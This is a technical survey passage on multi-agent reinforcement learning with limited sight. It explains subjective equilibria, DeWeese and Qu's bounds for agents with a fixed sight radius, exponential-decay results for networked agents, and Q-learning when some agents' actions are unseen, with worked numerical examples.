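Yongacoglu and colleagues study independent agents that do use Q-learning, but they guarantee only a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own table. The even mixture in the rival example is a subjective equilibrium because the two table entries are tied. With γ = 0.9, the mixture is worth 4 and alternating is worth about 5, so a policy in a subjective equilibrium can be far from a best reply.

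The agents learn in exploration phases like those of Arslan and Yüksel, but with randomized policies. Each agent keeps two tables, one estimating the best value it could get and one estimating the value of its current policy. At the end of each phase, it keeps its policy if the second value is close enough to the first at every observation. Otherwise it sometimes switches to a policy drawn at random from a finite set.

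Suppose the set in the rival example has nine policies, which guard 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the time, and the agent tolerates a shortfall of 0.2. With accurate estimates and γ = 0.9, the shortfall is 0 for the 50% policy, 0.24 for the 40% and 60% policies, and larger for the rest. The agent therefore keeps switching until it draws the 50% policy, which takes about nine random draws on average. No policy has to become greedy, so the conflict that stopped the GLIE learner does not arise.

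Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that several agents reach a subjective equilibrium with high probability if one exists, if the agents can reach one from any starting point when only dissatisfied agents change their policies, and if the phases are long enough. They prove this for games where players see the full state and for games where each player sees its own state and the distribution of all players' states.

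Under the second kind of observation, the player's table converges to its real optimal values against the other players if they all follow the same policy, because it then does not matter which of them is in which state. If their policies differ, it may not. In one example, three players occupy positions 0, 1 and 2. When free to move, one opponent stays where it is and the other always goes to position 2. A player at 0 that sees one player at each position cannot tell whether the opponent at 1 will stay or is about to leave. It could tell if it saw the same distribution twice in a row, so it needs memory to predict well.

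It is not known whether a subjective equilibrium exists for players with limited sight, except in special cases such as symmetric games. Kara and Yüksel suggest proving existence with a fixed-point theorem, which requires the limiting Q-values to depend continuously on all players' policies. Nobody has worked out when this continuity holds in general.

Agents that see only a fixed radius can still use the search. But if the finite set of policies contains no subjective equilibrium, some agent will always be dissatisfied and the search will never stop.

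## How much agents outside the radius matter

The corrected bound for fixed-radius learners assumes that unseen agents can affect rewards as much as nearby agents do. In many settings they cannot, at least not soon. For example, an agent on the far side of a grid has to cross it before it can collide with the learner, and discounting reduces the weight of rewards that far in the future.

### Distance and delay

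DeWeese and Qu (2024), in *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP*, turn this idea into a theorem for agents that maximize the sum of everyone's rewards. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a decision problem with a state that changes in response to actions.) Their model makes three assumptions about distance:

- Two agents affect each other's rewards only when they are at most R apart.
- Two agents see each other when they are at most V apart, and V is larger than R.
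- Each agent moves at most one unit per step, and its movement depends only on its own state and action.

Two agents that start more than V apart are still more than V − 2δ apart after δ steps, even if they walk straight toward each other. They therefore cannot affect each other's rewards for the first

c = ⌊(V − R)/2⌋

steps. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, a sight radius of 11 gives c = 5. Rewards after five steps have a weight of 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and the first reward that the two agents can influence jointly comes a step later, with a weight of 0.53. With a radius of 41, c is 20 and the two weights are 0.12 and 0.11. Every two extra units of sight multiply the weight by γ, so halving it takes about 13 more units at γ = 0.9 and 27 at γ = 0.95.

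To see what limited sight costs, suppose that at every step the agents plan the best joint actions for steps 0 to c, take the first action and then plan again. Agents that cannot see each other can plan separately, because neither affects the other's rewards within that time. Let W(s) be the value of the best plan from state s, and let r̃ be the largest possible size of the total reward in one step. The argument has two parts:

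1. The plan ignores only the rewards from step c + 1 on, so the best policy with full sight is worth at most W(s) + γ^(c+1) r̃/(1 − γ).
2. After the first step, the agents are in some state s′ with c steps of the old plan left. A new plan can copy those steps and add one more, which costs at most γ^c r̃. The first reward is therefore, on average, at least W(s) − γW(s′) − γ^(c+1) r̃. When we add up these inequalities over time with discounting, the W terms cancel except for the first. The agents earn at least W(s) − γ^(c+1) r̃/(1 − γ).

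Together, these give a loss of at most 2γ^(c+1) r̃/(1 − γ), the bound DeWeese and Qu prove for this policy. They call it the First Step Finite Horizon Optimal policy.

### Three policies and their bounds

DeWeese and Qu analyze two other policies. Under the Amalgam policy, each group of agents in contact plays its best joint policy as if no other agents existed. Under the Cutoff policy, each group plans as if agents that lose contact never affect each other again. The table gives the bounds on the loss as multiples of r̃, for γ = 0.9 and R = 1.

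| Policy | Bound on the loss | V = 11 | V = 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Step | 2γ^(c+1)/(1 − γ) | 10.6 | 2.2 |
| Cutoff | (2 − γ)γ^(c+1)/(1 − γ)² | 58.5 | 12.0 |
| Amalgam | 2γ^(c+1)/(1 − γ)² | 106.3 | 21.9 |

Every policy has a value between −10r̃ and 10r̃, so no loss can exceed 20r̃. The Amalgam bound is therefore uninformative at both radii, and the Cutoff bound is uninformative at V = 11. Even the First Step bound falls below r̃ only when V reaches 57.

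The First Step bound cannot be much tighter in general. DeWeese and Qu construct a game in which every policy of this kind loses at least ½γ^(c+2) r̃/(1 − γ), or 2.4r̃ for c = 5. They describe the loss as order γ^V, but the exponent in their theorems is about V/2, and their lower bound rules out the faster rate. For V = 41, γ^V is 0.013 and γ^(c+1) is 0.11.

In one simulation, two agents approach the same target from opposite sides and pay a heavy penalty for coming within 20 units of each other. The best policy with full sight earns 8.85. The Amalgam policy earns 6.74 with a radius of 25, 8.26 with 35 and 8.85 with 45, while the Cutoff policy earns −5.38 with a radius of 25. But in a game that rewards agents for staying close together, the Cutoff policy earns 400, compared with 234 for the Amalgam policy and 497 for the best policy.

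Agents with a small radius can get stuck in a loop. Suppose two agents start at opposite ends of a row of three cells. Staying in the left cell earns 100 per step, staying in the right cell earns 10, and sharing a cell costs 500. Each agent sees one cell away. The agent on the right sees nobody and heads for the left cell. From the middle it sees that the left cell is taken and goes back. There it can't see the other agent and has no memory of it, so it sets out again. DeWeese and Qu call this penalty jittering.

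*Thinking Beyond Visibility*, DeWeese and Qu's 2025 follow-up, lets agents use memory to form a belief about where unseen agents are and plan with a "thinking radius" larger than their sight radius. In one version, each agent keeps estimates of where previously seen agents have gone and shares them with its group. This version beat the Amalgam and Cutoff policies in most of 11 grid simulations, and it stopped the jittering when the thinking radius was large enough. If the environment is deterministic and all agents start in view, its value approaches the full-sight optimum as the thinking radius and planning horizon grow, for any sight radius larger than R, because each agent can work out where everyone else has gone.

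The follow-up also proves a bound for any belief that is consistent with what the agents currently see. The bound is loose, and with γ = 0.9, R = 1 and a total reward of at most 1 in absolute value per step, it exceeds the largest possible loss until V reaches 77. A more general version lets nearby agents affect each other's movement, as in collisions, but its bound grows with the number of agents. The grid with crates still doesn't fit, because a lifted crate can reappear anywhere, so in a single step two distant agents can put a crate beside an agent that cannot see them.

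### Agents linked by a chain of sight

These results assume that an agent coordinates with everyone it can reach through a chain of agents, each within V of the next. If A sees B and B sees C, all three know each other's states and choose their actions jointly, even if A and C are too far apart to see each other. The proof needs this assumption because it divides the agents into groups that cannot affect each other for c steps. If A acts only on what it sees, while B responds to both A and C, the agents cannot be divided this way.

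Suppose V = 11, and A and B stand beside the same crate. C is 11 units from B and 12 from A, so B sees C and A does not. C needs at least six steps to come within one unit of A. But B may leave immediately to meet C, leaving A to lift alone and earn nothing. C has then changed A's reward without coming any closer to A, so the factor γ^(c+1) does not limit the effect.

DeWeese and Qu leave to future work the case where agents act only on what they see. This case includes the fixed-radius learners of Subramanian and colleagues, which do not communicate. Letting them communicate would not necessarily keep the problem small. In Multibattle each agent sees about seven others, so chains of sight probably link most of the 50 agents, and a group policy would come close to central control. The three policies also require a known model of the environment, so they show how much a planner loses from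 limited sight but not whether a learner would learn these policies.

### Influence on a fixed network

*Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) gives learning results for agents that stay in place. Each agent occupies a node of a fixed network and has its own state. Its next state depends on its own action and on the current states of itself and its direct neighbours. For example, the queue on a road depends on the traffic lights and on the queues on adjoining roads. Each agent chooses its action based only on its own state, and its reward depends only on that state and action. The agents maximize their average reward.

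In this model, influence travels one link per step. A change more than κ links away cannot reach an agent before step κ + 1. If rewards lie between 0 and r̄, such a change therefore alters the agent's Q-value by at most

γ^(κ+1) r̄/(1 − γ).

Qu and colleagues call this exponential decay. The exponent of γ is κ + 1 instead of about half the distance, because these agents cannot move toward each other. With γ = 0.9, Q-values range from 0 to 10r̄, and the bound is 5.3r̄ for κ = 5 and 1.1r̄ for κ = 20.

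The influence of agents outside the radius can fade much faster with distance if the effects of the starting state die out quickly. Suppose that, from any starting point, the distribution of an agent's state and action is within μᵗ of its long-run distribution after t steps. The bound on that influence then becomes 2(γμ)^(κ+1) r̄/(1 − γμ), which is 0.03r̄ for γ = 0.9, μ = 0.5 and κ = 5.

Exponential decay also depends on agents acting only on nearby states. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) proves the rate γ for policies that use the states of direct neighbours. If agents act on states up to k links away, influence can travel k links per step, because each agent reacts immediately to what it sees. Influence from outside the radius then takes only about κ/k steps to reach the learner. If k equals κ, an agent just outside the radius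 can affect the learner's reward one step later, and widening the radius does not lengthen this delay. This is the network version of the problem with A, B and C.

With narrow policies, exponential decay allows a much smaller table. Each agent keeps a truncated Q-function, whose entries depend only on the states and actions within κ links, and updates it as if these were the full state:

Q̂(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q̂(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q̂(s′, a′) ],

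where a′ is the joint action that the nearby agents actually take next. While all policies stay fixed, the table's error settles to at most 2γ^(κ+1) r̄/(1 − γ)³. The extra factors of 1/(1 − γ) come mostly from errors in later values, which build up as in the earlier bound for errors that never fade. At γ = 0.9, this bound improves on the trivial 10r̄ only from κ = 50.

The table also grows quickly with κ. On a line network where each agent has two states and two actions, it has 1,024 entries for κ = 2 and 4.2 million for κ = 5. In a dense network, almost every agent is within a few links, so the method loses its advantage.

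The full algorithm alternates between estimating the truncated Q-functions and adjusting each policy slightly to raise the shared reward. It approaches policies that no small change would improve much, but these may not be the best local policies. Later work such as *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) still relies on exponential decay and truncated Q-functions.

Qu and colleagues avoided Q-learning because its policies are hard to keep local. The greedy action in a truncated table depends on everything within κ links, so influence would again travel κ links per step. Fixed-radius Q-learners have the same problem, since they choose actions from a table that covers everything they see.

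*Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2022) studies cooperating agents that earn a bonus for acting randomly and can base their actions on states up to κ links away. It proves that as κ grows, the best such policies approach the optimum for agents that see the whole network, but only at a polynomial rate. If the loss from limited sight shrinks like 1/κ, for example, halving it means doubling the radius. With an exponential rate of γ^κ and γ = 0.9, about seven more links would be enough.

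The proof starts from policies whose dependence on distant agents fades polynomially with distance. Improving such a policy preserves this property, so the optimal policy has it too. The bonus for randomness helps by making agents respond smoothly to values. Without it, a distant agent could change which of two nearly equal actions an agent chooses, and the effect could then pass from agent to agent without fading.

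### Networked potential games

*Convergence Rates for Localized Actor-Critic in Networked Markov Potential Games* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies truncated Q-functions to agents with different interests. Each agent has its own potential function, rather than one for the whole game, and that function has to track only the gains of agents within a set number of links. One example is a traffic network where commuters slow each other down on shared roads.

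Each agent acts on its own state but estimates its Q-values from the states of agents up to κ_c links away. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend on agents up to κ_r links away, the error from leaving out agents farther than κ_c is at most 2γ^(κ_c − κ_r + 1)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and κ_r = 1, this bound is 11.8 for κ_c = 5, which exceeds the largest possible Q-value of 10. It falls to 2.4 for κ_c = 20, but a longer range requires more communication during learning.

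Zhou and colleagues bound the most an agent could gain by deviating, averaged over all policies produced during learning. The number of samples needed to reach an accuracy of ε grows like 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. Some error remains from truncation, exploration and the approximation of the Q-function. They describe their result as the first such bound for competitive games that does not depend on the number of agents. However, the exploration error is proportional to the number of agents times the exploration rate, so agents in larger networks must explore less to keep it small.

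The theorem also assumes that, throughout learning, the probability of choosing a best action stays above some positive constant in every state. This holds when agents know their gradients exactly, but sampling noise can violate this assumption. Zhou and colleagues hope to relax it. The guarantee covers the average over the run, so it does not show that the final policies are close to an equilibrium.

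*Asymmetric Network Games* (2025) proves convergence to approximate equilibria in one-shot network games using a potential function that matches each agent's gain from changing its action only to within an error α. The learners either take turns playing best replies or all follow their gradients at once.

### From a local equilibrium to the full game

Zhou and colleagues define equilibrium only among policies in which each agent acts only on its own state. An agent that could see every agent's state might still gain by deviating, but a short argument establishes when it cannot gain much.

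Fix the distribution of the starting state, and let Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) be agent i's expected discounted reward. Suppose that, against any fixed local policies of the others, agent i's best local policy earns at most ε less than its best policy with full sight. If π is an equilibrium among local policies, then

Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ max over local σᵢ of Jᵢ(σᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ max over all σᵢ of Jᵢ(σᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − ε.

The first inequality holds because π is a local equilibrium, and the second holds by assumption. No agent can gain more than ε by deviating, even to a policy that depends on the full state, so π is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the full game. If π is only a δ-equilibrium among local policies, it is a (δ + ε)-Nash equilibrium of the full game.

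The bounds for cooperative agents show that some joint policy with limited sight is nearly as good as the best joint policy with full sight. They do not establish this assumption, which is about one agent's best reply when the other agents' policies are fixed and may use information that the agent lacks.

For example, suppose A and B play matching pennies at every step, with A as the matcher. B can see a third agent, C, whose lamp is on or off at random each step, but A cannot. B shows heads when the lamp is on and tails when it is off, while A chooses at random with equal probabilities. With limited sight this is an equilibrium, because B's coin looks random to A, and B cannot predict A's. If A could see the lamp, A would win every time instead of half the time, a discounted gain of 0.5/0.05 = 10 with γ = 0.95. A larger radius does not help if C is still visible only to B.

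If A and B instead both earned 1 for matching, they could always show heads, and limited sight would not lower their payoffs. The competitive game also has a local equilibrium that remains an equilibrium under full sight, in which B ignores the lamp and randomizes independently, but a learning rule would have to favour that equilibrium. Sharing information through B, as the groups of DeWeese and Qu do, would solve the problem, but here B has no incentive to tell A about the lamp.

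Neuman and Tuschmann (2026), in *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs*, identify a class of games where local calculations give an approximate equilibrium of the full game. Each player's payoff must be smooth and strongly concave in their own strategy, and the map from everyone's strategies to their best replies must be a contraction. These games have exactly one equilibrium, and repeated best replies converge to it.

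Each round of best replies brings in information from one link further away. If the contraction factor is ½, ten rounds reduce the error to less than 0.1% of its initial size, and the result for each player depends only on players within ten links. Neuman and Tuschmann use this to build ε-Nash equilibria of the full game from smaller local games, where ε shrinks exponentially as the radius grows. Their theorem requires best replies to contract, which rules out matching pennies, where a best reply jumps from one coin to the other. It describes the equilibrium and does not show that Q-learners would reach it.

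### Q-learning with partly visible actions

Donmez and Sayin's convergence proof covers a form of Q-learning for repeated games in which each agent's reward is a sum of payoffs from pairwise games. One graph shows whose actions affect whose rewards, and a second shows who can see whose actions. The second graph can have any structure but stays fixed during learning.

Each agent splits its Q-value for an action into a part from the neighbours it sees and a part from those it cannot see. It knows the payoffs of its pairwise games with visible neighbours, so it can update the first part for all its actions, including those it did not take. To update the second part, it subtracts these known payoffs from its actual reward and moves its estimate for the action it took toward the remainder. For example, if an agent earns 1.5 and 0.5 came from a visible neighbour, it moves that estimate toward 1.0.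 As in individual Q-learning, it takes larger steps for actions that it rarely chooses.

The agent estimates how much unseen agents contributed to its reward on average when it took a given action, without guessing what they did. This avoids the bias that fixed-radius learners get from recording rewards under the wrong mean action. In zero-sum and potential games, the running averages of all agents' actions converge to a quantal response equilibrium, and the Q-values approach the true values against those averages.

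In simulations with four agents and three actions each, missing observations slowed learning more in potential games than in zero-sum games. The simulations used a temperature of 0.25, at which noise in an agent's choices can reduce its payoff by up to about 0.12 per repetition.

The game has no states, so what an unseen agent does now doesn't change the situation later. Updates also contain no estimates of future value, where errors build up in stochastic games. Donmez and Sayin leave stochastic games to future work. Agents that move would break the assumption of an unchanging graph, because the neighbours within their fixed radius would change between steps.
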